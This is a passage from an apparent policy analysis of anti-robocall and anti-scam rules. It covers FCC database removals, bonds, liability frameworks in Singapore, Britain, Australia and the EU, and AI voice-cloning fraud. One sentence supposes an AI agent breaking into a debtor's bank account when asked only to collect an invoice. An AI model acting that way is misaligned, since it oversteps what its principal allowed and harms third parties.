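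The minimum periods are short, but actual cases take much longer. The FCC sent SK Teleco a notice of suspected illegal traffic on December 2, 2025, and an initial determination on April 20, 2026, according to its final order (FCC, 2026). It removed the company, which had failed to respond adequately to 16 tracebacks, on June 12, 192 days after the first notice. In those 192 days, one customer like the robocaller in Frankel's example, who places 200,000 calls each working day, could have made about 27 million calls.

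The FCC removed Belthrough from its database about six months after sending it a notice in September 2025. In the meantime, the company kept transmitting suspected illegal robocalls, some impersonating banks and internet providers, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Belthrough had promised in its database filing to cooperate with investigations. Because it ignored the FCC, the agency treated the filing as wilfully deficient and used the faster, two-step removal process.

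### The removals of August 2025

The largest removals were mainly over deficient filings rather than particular scam calls. Providers had to update their filings by February 26, 2024. In March, the FCC wrote to those that had missed the deadline, and in December it sent a final warning to 2,411 of them. On August 6, 2025, it removed 185, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback as the company that originated the call, brought it into the country, or didn't respond. On August 25, it removed another 1,203. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* puts the two groups combined at about 13.7 percent of all filings.

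This did change what carriers do. About 1,000 of the 2,411 providers avoided removal, presumably most of them by correcting their filings or giving an acceptable explanation. Many of the others had ignored the FCC for more than a year but contacted it soon after losing access to the network. The FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026) describes a "large influx" of requests to return. None of the fines or lawsuits described here got so many companies to respond so quickly.

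However, the evidence shows only that the companies changed their paperwork. The FCC removed the 1,203 companies, including Optus, one of Australia's largest phone companies, for incomplete filings, whether or not they had carried scam calls. The agency soon let some providers back provisionally to avoid disrupting their customers' service. By March 2026, 35 of these, including Optus, still had faulty filings and had not answered the FCC's emails. On September 2, the FCC (2026) announced that it had again removed 14 of those 35. Even a company that has already lost access may not take the next warning seriously.

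In TransNexus' sample, the share of calls that arrived signed also rose over the year after the removals. The removals may have contributed, because a filing must state whether the provider signs its calls. But the FCC had recently tightened its signing rules and required providers to use their own certificates, and the figures can't separate the two possible causes.

The FCC says it has removed more than 1,400 providers since January 2025. The two August orders account for 1,388 of them, so few removals were for what a company did with calls. On November 13, 2026, the agency removed eight providers that had ignored multiple requests for information about suspected robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). These removals punish the behaviour that most directly protects scammers, and the violation is easy to verify. But eight is few compared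 with the 49 habitual non-responders Tom Walker counted.

It is also unclear how completely removal stops a company's calls. Voximplant was among the 185 providers removed on August 6, 2025, and asked to return a week later. The FCC's *Voximplant, Inc* (2026), a July settlement, reports that Voximplant had since appeared in 20 tracebacks as the originating provider, but doesn't give the calls' dates. Calls placed before August 6 could have turned up later only because tracing takes time, but any placed afterwards would mean that another provider was still accepting Voximplant's traffic. The FCC agreed to reinstate the company once it had appointed a compliance officer and adopted new procedures.

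### Returning under a new name

A removed company may not register again without the FCC's permission, but its owners can try to register a different company. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two earlier companies that had received cease-and-desist letters. The names had changed, but the staff, internet addresses and customers were the same. The agency also suspects that some people register companies that don't yet operate so that they can switch to one immediately after a removal.

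The database's growth since the removals shows how little removal limits entry. If the 1,388 removed filings were 13.7 percent of the total, the database held about 10,100 before the removals and 8,700 after them. By July 2026 it held more than 11,000. If TransNexus and the FCC count filings in the same way, at least 2,000 companies had joined or rejoined in under a year. Many of them must be honest. Some were returning with permission, and the FCC had reminded mobile service resellers that they must also register. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of these companies belong to owners whose earlier companies the FCC removed.

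Exclusion deters much less when owners can return under a new name. It adds a term, e × X, to the right-hand side of the screening condition, where e is the yearly chance of removal and X is what the owner loses by it. Suppose e is one in five for the provider that earns $75,000 a month from robocalls. If the owner is back in business after two weeks, X is about $37,500 and the expected loss is $7,500 a year. If the owner can never return and would otherwise have stayed in business for five years, X is $4.5 million and the expected loss is $900,000 a year, which is nearly enough on its own to justify spending $1 million on screening.

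In July, the FCC proposed ways to make a company's removal also apply to its owner. The agency asks whether to bar owners, managers and the agents who prepare filings, for a set period or permanently. It would also hold back a suspicious new filing before publication, such as one that shares an address, phone number or director with a removed company. A scammer can get around these checks with a stolen identity or a friend's name. The checks will also catch some honest companies, because unrelated small firms often share offices and suppliers. The agency asks how certain a match should be before it automatically rejects a filing.

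### Scorecards and bonds

In September 2026, the FCC proposed a public scorecard that would rate phone companies on how well they protect consumers from illegal robocalls. It hopes people will compare providers and companies will improve in response (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). This could work on the large companies that sell phone service to the public, since they would lose customers over a bad rating. Small originating providers have no such customers, and robocallers might even use the list to find companies that ask few questions.

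The scorecard might do more good if carriers used it to choose their trading partners. A provider that depends on one downstream company could not ignore a low score if that company refused to deal with low scorers. Carriers would also have to be suspicious of new companies, which would have no score. Otherwise, an owner could erase a low score by changing the company's name.

In May 2024 the FCC created a formal label for persistent robocall threats and applied it to a group it calls Royal Tiger. In January 2025 it added a second group, Green Mirage, over a mortgage-relief scam. The label helps foreign regulators recognise these groups, but it doesn't require other carriers to refuse their calls.

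H.R. 6152, a bill before Congress, would require phone companies to post a bond before doing business, which would put money at risk in advance. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could push companies and their insurers to screen traffic more carefully. The FCC is considering a similar requirement for a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the company doesn't. The bank would then have a reason to investigate the company first. Consumer groups told the FCC that such guarantees would ensure that registered providers are "more than hollow shell companies".

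A bond would make the defendant able to pay, but the money would still be hard to reach. The FCC's main proposal is to draw on the bond only for penalties that a court has ordered, so someone would still have to sue. Suppose the bond is $500,000, the amount the FCC has required of satellite operators. If the chance of being held to account is one in five and the Justice Department pursues two cases in nine, the expected loss is about $22,000 a year.

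Bonds would do more against companies that return under new names. If a bank demands full security from a firm with no history, an owner who wants three companies in reserve has to tie up $1.5 million. The main drawback is that an honest start-up would face the same demand. The FCC asks whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years. That would spare most established firms but also give scammers a reason to buy old, inactive companies.

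Neither the scorecard nor a bond requirement for phone companies appears to be in force, so there is no evidence yet of how carriers would respond.

### Excluding AI resellers and compute providers

Model providers already exclude individual resellers by closing their accounts, but a reseller can then buy from a competitor or open a new account under another name. An AI version of the RMD would list the companies that may resell access to models and forbid model providers and cloud platforms from supplying any others. Removing a reseller from the list would cut it off from all the leading American models at once. Only a few suppliers would have to check the list, whereas thousands of carriers have to check the FCC's.

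A hidden proxy network like the one Anthropic found would never apply for a listing. The register would still help, because a model provider that discovered unlisted resale could close the accounts without showing that any user had committed fraud. But the network could open more accounts, so closing them would work only as well as the checks on new customers.

A reseller removed from the list could also switch to open-weight models. Customers who wanted help with difficult hacking would notice the difference, because the strongest models are better at it, but those who wanted a polite message impersonating a bank's security department probably would not.

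Small compute providers are harder to exclude than phone companies. A phone company can't reach the public unless another carrier accepts its calls, but a compute provider that owns its machines needs no competitor's consent, because customers connect to it over the internet. A government would have to act through the companies the provider depends on, such as its data centre, internet carrier or bank. Those companies know even less about its users than it does, and cutting its internet connection would also take down every lawful website on its machines. Chip makers could refuse to sell it more chips, but the ones it already has would keep working. Exclusion would be practical mainly for firms that rent computers from a large cloud company and resell the time.

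It is also unsettled who could order a reseller's exclusion. A model provider can refuse a reseller under its own contract. If several providers agreed to refuse the same reseller, they would risk an antitrust claim, especially since they compete with resellers for customers. The FCC's powers over phone networks don't seem to cover access to AI models. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule for cloud companies didn't apply to American resellers. A general register with mandatory exclusion would probably need a new law.

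Such a law would face a due-process objection that already applies to the phone rules. A carrier can insist on a jury trial before it pays a fine, but an agency procedure without a jury can remove it from the RMD, after which it can lose its whole business in two days. The Supreme Court's ruling concerned money penalties, so it doesn't remove this imbalance. The FCC can answer that it gives carriers notice, time to correct mistakes and a way to return to the RMD. However, it has proposed cutting the response period from 10 days to five, and it asks whether carriers in the worst cases should receive any warning before the removal order.

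The case for quick exclusion is strongest when the violation is easy to check, such as a reseller's failure to register or to answer a trace request. Whether a reseller knowingly served abusers is harder to establish because it may depend on the meaning of thousands of prompts, so a reseller accused of this should get a hearing before it loses API access. In an emergency, a regulator could immediately stop the reseller from taking new customers and give existing ones 30 days to move. A clinic whose software depends on the reseller should not lose service because another customer wrote scam scripts.

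Someone independent of the model providers should hear appeals, because the providers may gain a reseller's customers if the reseller is cut off. A formal procedure would also be fairer than quiet pressure from officials, because constitutional due process binds the government but not private companies. If officials merely persuade a model provider to drop a reseller, the reseller may get no explanation or hearing beyond what its contract promises.

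## Should intermediaries pay for victims' losses?

Fining a phone company or removing it from the FCC's database punishes the company but doesn't return the money scammers took from victims. Some governments have therefore started to make banks, phone companies or online platforms compensate victims. This could also improve screening, because victims have a strong reason to claim refunds, so a company that owes them is more likely to have to pay than one that only risks a fine.

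### When should a third party be liable?

The law professor Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from but might be able to prevent. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper can stop the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability works under four conditions:

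- Ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more obliging one.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Scam calls meet the first two conditions, since many callers are abroad or penniless and small carriers profit from their traffic. The third is doubtful, because a robocaller refused by one provider can usually find another. It is even more doubtful for scam scripts, which a fraudster can get from an open-weight model without anyone's cooperation.

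Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, applied similar reasoning to internet providers whose customers spread computer viruses. They started with a case in which indirect liability is unnecessary. If a retailer's delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, it hardly matters which of them the law holds liable, because they can divide the risk in the employment contract. But if the driver has no money, the retailer gains when only the driver is liable, because an injured pedestrian can't collect more than the driver owns. A phone company gains in the same way when its customer is a shell company with no assets.

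Liability may then make sense for two reasons, which Lichtman and Posner call control and activity level. A company with control can detect or deter the wrongdoing. An internet provider, for example, can compare a customer's traffic with past use, much as a bank looks for odd card purchases. Control supports a negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it failed to take sensible precautions. The activity-level argument applies even to a company that can't prevent the wrongdoing. If it has to pay for the harm, it will raise its price, and people will buy less of the harmful service or switch to a safer one. This supports strict liability, under which the company pays even if it did nothing wrong.

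Lichtman and Posner treated control and activity level as necessary but not sufficient for liability. They thought it would be a mistake, for example, to hold phone companies liable for crank calls. A phone company could deter these calls by monitoring calling patterns, but that would invade privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls to prevent a fairly small harm. Scam calls do far more damage than crank calls, so the same comparison may favour liability today.

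### Would liable companies turn away honest customers?

The usual objection is that a liable company will drop any customer who looks risky, because it earns little from each one. Suppose a model provider earns 10 cents each time a customer copies a voice, and one copy in 10,000 leads to a $10,000 fraud. If the provider had to pay for every fraud, its expected liability would be $1 per copy, ten times what it earns. It would have to charge more, check its customers or refuse the ones it doesn't know.

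A higher price is not in itself a mistake, since the extra dollar reflects real harm. For Lichtman and Posner, the problem is that some users' activity benefits other people. A volunteer who records free audiobooks for blind listeners may stop if the price rises, even though the listeners would gladly have paid the extra dollar between them. Lichtman and Posner would keep the liability and subsidise such users. They point out that nobody proposes relaxing restaurant hygiene rules because restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops. Their reasoning is sound, but a legislature that imposes the liability may never enact the subsidy.

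Another objection is that people take less care when someone else will pay. Lichtman and Posner answer that the law can reduce compensation for careless victims, as it does for careless pedestrians hit by cars. Britain's experience gives some evidence on this.

A third reply is that liability may be unnecessary. Technology Liberation Front (2012) presented a paper arguing that internet providers already enforce informal rules against malicious software, including punishment and redress, and that Lichtman and Posner had ignored these rules. Such peer pressure probably works best among companies that need each other's goodwill. Phone carriers also depend on one another, yet providers that specialise in robocalls have kept finding partners.

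### Singapore's order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. It covers phishing scams in which someone impersonates a real organisation, lures the victim to a fake website and uses the victim's login details to take money from their account. *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, an infographic from the country's telecom regulator, IMDA, calls the order of payment a "waterfall". The bank first checks whether it met its duties, and pays if it didn't. If it did, the phone company checks whether it met its own, and pays if it didn't. If both complied, the victim bears the loss.

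Under Singapore's framework for phishing scams, a company that breaches any of its duties must bear the full loss, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024). If a bank and a phone company both breach their duties, the bank bears the full loss, as a minister explained in Leader of the Opposition's *Coverage of Shared Responsibility Framework Against Phishing Scams* (2023). The regulators put the bank first in line because it holds the customer's money.

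The original proposal gave banks four duties, including notifying customers of outgoing payments. Regulators then added a fifth, real-time surveillance for payments that drain an account, according to MAS and IMDA's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Infocomm Media Development Authority Of Singapore Announce* (2024). Banks must block or hold such payments for at least 24 hours. The duty applies to accounts with S$50,000 or more. A lower threshold could produce too many false alerts, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining*.

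Phone companies have three duties, all concerning text messages. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists them:

- accept texts that display a sender's name only from authorised aggregators, the firms that send messages in bulk
- block such texts from anyone else
- scan all texts for known malicious links

Nothing on this list applies to voice calls. The four main mobile operators said they had already carried out all three duties, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Singapore's major mobile network operators assures public of compliance*, so the framework gave them little new to do, but it made future lapses expensive.

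The framework's main weakness is that it excludes payments the victim authorised (Mondaq, *Combatting Payment Account Fraud*, 2024). In the first half of 2025, victims made or approved the payments themselves in 79 percent of Singapore's scam cases, according to MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), so at most about a fifth of cases could qualify.

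Scam losses in Singapore fell by about S$200 million, or 18 percent, in 2025 but still exceeded S$900 million, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Committee of Supply Debate 2026 on Advancing the Whole-of-Society Effort* (2026). The framework probably explains little of the fall, because it excludes many cases and the government also introduced many other measures. Nobody seems to have published how often banks or phone companies have paid under it.

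### Britain makes both banks pay

British rules cover the payments that Singapore's leave out. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers whom a scammer tricks into sending money to another British account. The victim's firm repays the customer, normally within five business days, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost. Both firms are liable even if they did nothing wrong, so this is close to strict liability.

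The victim's firm must reimburse up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse to reimburse a customer who took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The scheme doesn't require phone companies or online platforms to contribute, and it excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

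Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, offers the best evidence on whether paying victims changes what intermediaries do. It covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the account holder makes the payment. In the reimbursement scheme's first year, the value of these scams was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54 to 65 percent.

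The rule applied to all payment firms at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But it changed some firms' incentives more than others'. Many large banks had already been refunding their own customers under a voluntary code, while few other firms had. Hardly any firm had paid for losses when the stolen money went into an account it provided. If liability works, the biggest changes should appear among firms outside the code and in checks on incoming money.

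Interviews with the firms fit this prediction. One firm outside the code said its chief executive had led a review of its fraud controls because of the new rule, which it called "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added software to score payments, held risky ones for review and improved its checks on incoming money. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Banks that had followed the code mostly said the rule sped up work they had already planned.

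The fraud figures support the same conclusion. Frontier Economics measured fraud at each firm as a share of the value of all its payments. Among the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud, those rates fell by between 52 and 94 percent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest fall was 23 percent, and some firms made no progress. Part of this pattern may be chance, because a firm that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next. But chance alone seems unlikely to explain falls as large as 94 percent, especially given the evidence from the interviews.

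Victims don't seem to have become careless. Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and firms rejected about 3 percent of claims by value for lack of care and 0.5 percent as false claims by the customer. The rejection figures may be too low, since firms find carelessness hard to prove and a few suspect more false claims than they can show.

The evaluation also found that total refunds stayed about the same, because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million, before allowing for any fraud that moved elsewhere.

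Publishing each large bank's fraud and refund figures, a policy that began a year earlier, had much less effect. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but there was no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. This suggests that the FCC's proposed robocall scorecard may also have little effect, since it too relies on public comparison.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation undercounts frauds that victims discover late, such as romance and investment scams. Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so its 21 percent figure is weak evidence about those scams. The regulator's own dashboard puts the refund rate at 88 percent, or £316 million, over the 18 months to March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator (2026)), compared with 65 percent in the evaluation. The dashboard excludes claims the scheme doesn't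 cover, while the evaluation includes some of them.

Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees complained that the scheme puts the burden on payment firms when many scams begin on a phone network or an online platform. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator promised figures by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. Those figures may embarrass the platforms, but they won't make them share the cost of reimbursing victims.

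### Australia and the European Union spread the duty

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, phone companies and digital platforms. The government's designation of the three sectors took effect on May 23, 2026 (HSF Kramer, *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework*, 2026). Companies had until September 1 to join a dispute resolution scheme, and most of their duties to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams are due to start on March 31, 2027 (Baker McKenzie, *Australia*, 2026). Companies face penalties of up to A$50 million for a breach, and victims can sue for damages (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026).

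In May the government also proposed that victims who lose less than A$3,000 should get an automatic refund without a full investigation. This proposal and the detailed codes for each sector apparently remain unfinished. For larger losses, someone has to work out each company's share of the blame. *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules* (Galvin and Kiley, 2026) predicts that victims will simply claim from their bank and won't help it identify the phone company or platform through which the scammer reached them. The bank would then struggle to pass on any of the cost.

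European Union negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. If a scammer poses as an employee of the victim's bank, the bank must refund the full amount, provided the victim reports the fraud to the bank and the police (Taylor Wessing (2025)). For other frauds, the bank pays if it lacked adequate safeguards. A bank that has refunded a customer can recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Large platforms and search engines will also have to limit financial services advertisements to authorised firms (Lewis Silkin, *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025)).

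The rules apply to telecom firms only "in some cases", according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The agreed right is to recover money from platforms. A parliamentary committee voted on the text on May 5, 2026 (ECOVIS, *RegRally Insights*, 2026), but the rules don't appear to be in force yet.

| Scheme | Who compensates the victim | Role of phone companies | Limit on compensation | State in December 2026 |
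|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The bank if it breached a duty, otherwise the phone company if it did | Second in line; three duties about texts | Full loss, but only for payments the victim didn't authorise | In force since December 2024; effect on losses unmeasured |
| Britain | The victim's payment firm, which recovers half from the receiving firm | None | £85,000 per claim | In force since October 2024; fraud about 21 percent lower in the first year |
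| Australia | Any company in the three sectors whose breach contributed to the loss | Full duties, alongside banks and platforms | Automatic refund proposed for losses under A$3,000 | Most duties start in March 2027 |
| European Union | The bank, for impersonation of bank staff or inadequate safeguards | Limited | Full refund for impersonation of bank staff | Agreed but apparently not in force |

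Only the British scheme has produced usable evidence, and it covers firms that handle the stolen money. These firms know the sending and receiving accounts, the amount and the time of every payment. Phone companies and model providers know much less about a scam.

### What AI providers already owe to victims

No country appears to have included model providers in a loss-sharing scheme. An American defrauded with an AI-generated voice would have to sue the provider under general law, which offers several routes, none of them easy.

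In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the provider owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. American courts don't usually require a company to protect strangers from its customers' crimes, and they are reluctant to award strangers damages for purely financial losses. A scam victim faces both obstacles, but would have a stronger claim against a provider that ignored repeated warnings about a particular customer.

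The victim could instead argue that the voice model is a defective product because it lets anyone copy a voice without the speaker's consent. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of a teenage user (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). But product law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but also excludes money sent to a scammer, covering only injury, damaged property and lost data.

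A victim who claims that the provider aided the fraud would have to show more than the provider's general awareness that some customers are criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use their ordinary services.

Even a strong claim might fail under Section 230, which says a service can't be treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A web host that stores a fraudster's recording can rely on this. It's harder to argue that a model that writes the script is passing on someone else's information. A voice model falls in between, since the fraudster supplies the words and the model generates the sound. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that the law might not protect AI-generated content, but the Supreme Court hasn't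 decided the question.

The recent state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, do not set up compensation for people defrauded by a provider's customers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, both due to take effect at the start of 2027, are similar. The Illinois law will also require annual audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The unfinished federal rule on identifying cloud customers would not set up compensation either.

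The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would address harms such as an AI agent breaking into a debtor's bank account when a customer asked it only to collect an unpaid invoice. It would be a poor fit for voice-cloning fraud, because a model that reads a fraudster's script in someone else's voice is doing what its user intended, even though the developer never wanted the fraud to happen.

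### A $10,000 scam with a cloned voice

A retired teacher gets a call that seems to come from her grandson. He says he has been arrested and needs $10,000 for bail. She sends the money from an account that holds $60,000. A fraudster had used a model provider's API to clone the grandson's voice from an online video.

Under Singapore's present rules, the teacher would get nothing, because she authorised the payment. American law generally has the same limit, since banks must refund unauthorised electronic payments but not most payments that customers are tricked into making. In Britain, the two payment firms would split the loss, paying about $5,000 each, if the money stayed in the country and she had taken enough care. Under the EU rules, her refund would depend on whether her bank's safeguards were adequate, because the caller posed as a relative rather than a bank employee.

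Now suppose that Singapore extended its framework to authorised payments and put the model provider third, after the bank and the phone company.

The bank's liability is assessed first. It notified her of the payment at once, and five sixths of her money is still in the account, so this doesn't look like rapid draining. The bank owes nothing because its records prove both facts.

The phone company is next, but Singapore's existing duties cover only texts, so it hasn't breached any. If the government added a duty not to vouch for numbers that callers have no right to use, a breach would be fairly simple to prove. The teacher knows when the call came, a trace leads to the originating provider, and the signature shows which grade that provider gave. If it gave an A to a spoofed number, it pays the $10,000 and nobody needs to consider the model provider. Suppose instead that it gave a C and did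 everything else the rules required.

That leaves the model provider. Suppose the law required it to identify anyone who copies a voice and to keep a recording of the speaker's consent.

| What someone has to show | Can they show it? |
|---|---|
| Which provider made the voice | Usually not. The call records don't name one, and a watermark helps only if the provider added it and someone recorded the call |
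| That the provider breached its duty | Yes, once someone has identified the provider. Either it has a recording of the grandson's consent or it doesn't |
| That the breach caused the loss | Hard. The fraudster might have used an open-weight voice model instead |

Singapore's order of payment largely avoids the third problem, because it depends on whether a company breached a duty. In an American negligence case, the teacher would also have to prove causation. The first problem remains in both systems. If police catch the fraudster and find payments to the provider, the teacher has a good claim. If they don't, or if the fraudster ran the voice model on their own computer, she bears the whole loss.

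The missing link also weakens the provider's incentive to take precautions. In the earlier example, one voice copy in 10,000 led to a $10,000 fraud, so the average copy did $1 of harm. If investigators identify the provider in one case in 20, a provider that doesn't check consent expects to pay only 5 cents per copy. A consent check that costs 20 cents per copy and prevents half the frauds would save the public 50 cents per copy, but it would reduce the provider's expected payments by only 2.5 cents, so the provider does better without it.

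A government could correct this by raising the payment. A provider that owed more than $40,000 for each proven $10,000 fraud would find the check worthwhile. The government could instead help investigators identify the provider more often. If they did so in more than one case in five, ordinary compensation would be enough to make the check worthwhile.

### Strict liability, fault or a safe harbour?

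The argument for strict liability is strongest when outsiders can't tell what precautions a company should have taken. Under it, a victim doesn't have to judge the provider's classifiers, and the provider can choose whichever precautions work best. Britain's experience shows that firms respond to this kind of rule. Firms there chose their own mix of software, staff and payment delays, and those with the most fraud generally improved the most.

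Strict liability could, though, discourage providers of AI-generated voices from making their output traceable. A provider that watermarks every voice gives victims the evidence to claim against it, while a competitor that adds no watermark and deletes its logs is much harder to identify and seldom pays. Banks can't escape liability this way, because every payment record identifies both accounts.

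Fault-based liability is easier on careful companies. A provider that checks identity and consent, keeps the required records and acts on warnings can offer voice copying without being liable for every fraud. It also has less reason to turn away unfamiliar customers. But someone has to define and prove fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases and order AI companies to disclose evidence. In 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. Even with such a law, the teacher would first have had to find the right provider.

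Listing the duties in advance makes fault easier to prove but limits protection to the frauds the drafters had in mind. Singapore's list doesn't cover voice calls or payments the victim approves, so a phone company can comply fully while its customers lose money to both.

Lichtman and Posner distinguish a safe harbour from immunity. Section 230 gives companies immunity against certain claims without requiring them to take particular precautions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives online services a safe harbour by limiting their liability for customers' copyright infringement only if they meet conditions such as promptly removing infringing material. A safe harbour for model providers could require watermarks and logs, so a provider that made its voices traceable would gain protection instead of attracting claims. But the conditions could become outdated, letting providers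 keep their protection by taking precautions that no longer prevent misuse.

A safe harbour also leaves the victim with nothing if every company complied. The EU's treatment of platforms suggests a way to separate the victim's refund from the dispute over fault. The bank would refund the victim first, then recover the money from a model provider that had ignored a specific warning about the customer behind the scam. The dates of the warning and of that customer's next request would settle most of the dispute. The first victim's bank would recover nothing, because nobody had yet warned the provider. But a bank that handles thousands of claims might notice the same watermark in 40 recordings, which no single victim could do, and give the provider that first warning.

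## Did fraud fall or move elsewhere?

American phone companies began signing calls in 2021, and the FCC has since added customer checks, blocking duties and removals from the network. If these measures work, Americans should be getting fewer scam calls and losing less money to them. Robocalls have fallen a little, but losses to scams have risen, both on the phone and elsewhere.

### Robocalls since 2019

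Most published robocall totals come from YouMail, which extrapolates from calls to users of its blocking app, and they include lawful calls as well as illegal ones. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that the yearly total fell from 58.5 billion in 2019 to 52.5 billion in 2025, though it mistakenly describes all of these as scam calls. The total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion over the past five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, so it has hardly changed since the first signing deadline.

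YouMail also sorts the calls by purpose. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, used YouMail's data to track telemarketing and scam calls. The 2026 figures come from YouMail's monthly releases.

| Period | All robocalls per month | Telemarketing and scam calls per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.9 billion | Just under 2.56 billion |
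| 2024 | 4.4 billion | 2.14 billion |
| 2025 | 4.4 billion | 2.56 billion (January to September) |
| April 2026 | 4.2 billion | About 2.5 billion |
| May 2026 (new sorting method) | 4.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| July 2026 (new sorting method) | 4.35 billion | 2.1 billion |

Monthly robocall volume fell and then rose again, which the yearly averages don't show. It dropped from about 5 billion calls in April 2025 to a low of just under 3.8 billion in October, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). The FCC's removal of 1,388 providers in August may have helped, but the decline had started months earlier. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that by July 2026 volume had risen more than 15 percent from the low and was about the same as in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, totals also dropped after earlier countermeasures,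 then rebounded as robocallers found ways around them, such as switching to new numbers. Even so, the 48.7 billion calls in the 12 months to July 2026 were the lowest 12-month total since September 2022.

TNS, which also counts robocalls, estimated 78.9 billion unwanted robocalls in 2021, far more than YouMail's total for all robocalls in any of these years. Neither company's totals deserve much trust, and each trend is useful only as long as the company keeps the same counting method.

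### How many of the calls are scams?

YouMail changed how it classifies robocalls in May 2026. Many lawful callers, such as those sending alerts, had begun to spread their calls over tens of thousands of numbers so that carriers would not flag them as spam. This tactic, called snowshoeing, used to be a sign of scammers and dubious telemarketers. YouMail therefore gave it less weight, and the share of calls it classed as telemarketing or scams dropped from 60 to 47 percent in a month, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026). About 600 million calls changed category, while the total number of calls barely changed.

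YouMail's change of method casts doubt on the most damaging statistic about the US rules, the 20 percent rise in telemarketing and scam calls from 2024 to 2025. The rise brought these calls slightly above their level in 2019, before Congress passed the TRACED Act. If lawful callers began snowshoeing (spreading their calls across many numbers) during 2025, the old method would have counted some of their calls as spam. Nobody has published the earlier figures under the new method, so the true rise could be much smaller than 20 percent.

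TransNexus reports scam calls separately from telemarketing. In October 2025, there were 65 percent more scam calls than a year earlier, although total robocalls had fallen by nearly a quarter (TransNexus' *Robocall trends in October 2025*). Scam calls made up 22 percent of all robocalls in April 2026, 17 percent in May and 27 percent in July (TransNexus' *Robocall trends in May 2026* and TransNexus' *Robocall trends in July 2026*). Swings that large within three months probably result partly from how the calls are classified. None of these series shows a lasting fall in scam calls since 2021.

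### Why calls, complaints and losses diverge

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025 (FTC, 2026). Reported losses from these scams rose nearly 20 percent to $3.5 billion, almost three times the 2020 figure. Reported losses from all types of fraud rose about 25 percent to roughly $16 billion, according to a separate FTC release.

Losses can rise while calls fall because they depend on two other things as well:

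losses = number of calls × share of calls that succeed × average loss

If calls fall by 10 percent, but the success rate increases by 20 percent and the average loss by 10 percent, total losses rise by 19 percent. The average loss can grow a great deal in scams that begin with a fake security alert, because victims believe they are protecting their money. An FTC official told Quartz (2026) that these victims "really move all of their funds", including retirement accounts.

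Complaints track annoyance more closely than harm. Based on figures in *Robocalls*, people made about 1.1 million robocall complaints to the Do Not Call Registry in 2024 and 1.6 million in 2025, yet YouMail's robocall total fell by 1 percent. Reports of government imposters rose by 40 percent in 2025, partly because of fake texts about unpaid road tolls, while losses to these imposters rose by about 17 percent. Many people who receive a toll text recognise it as fake, report it and lose nothing.

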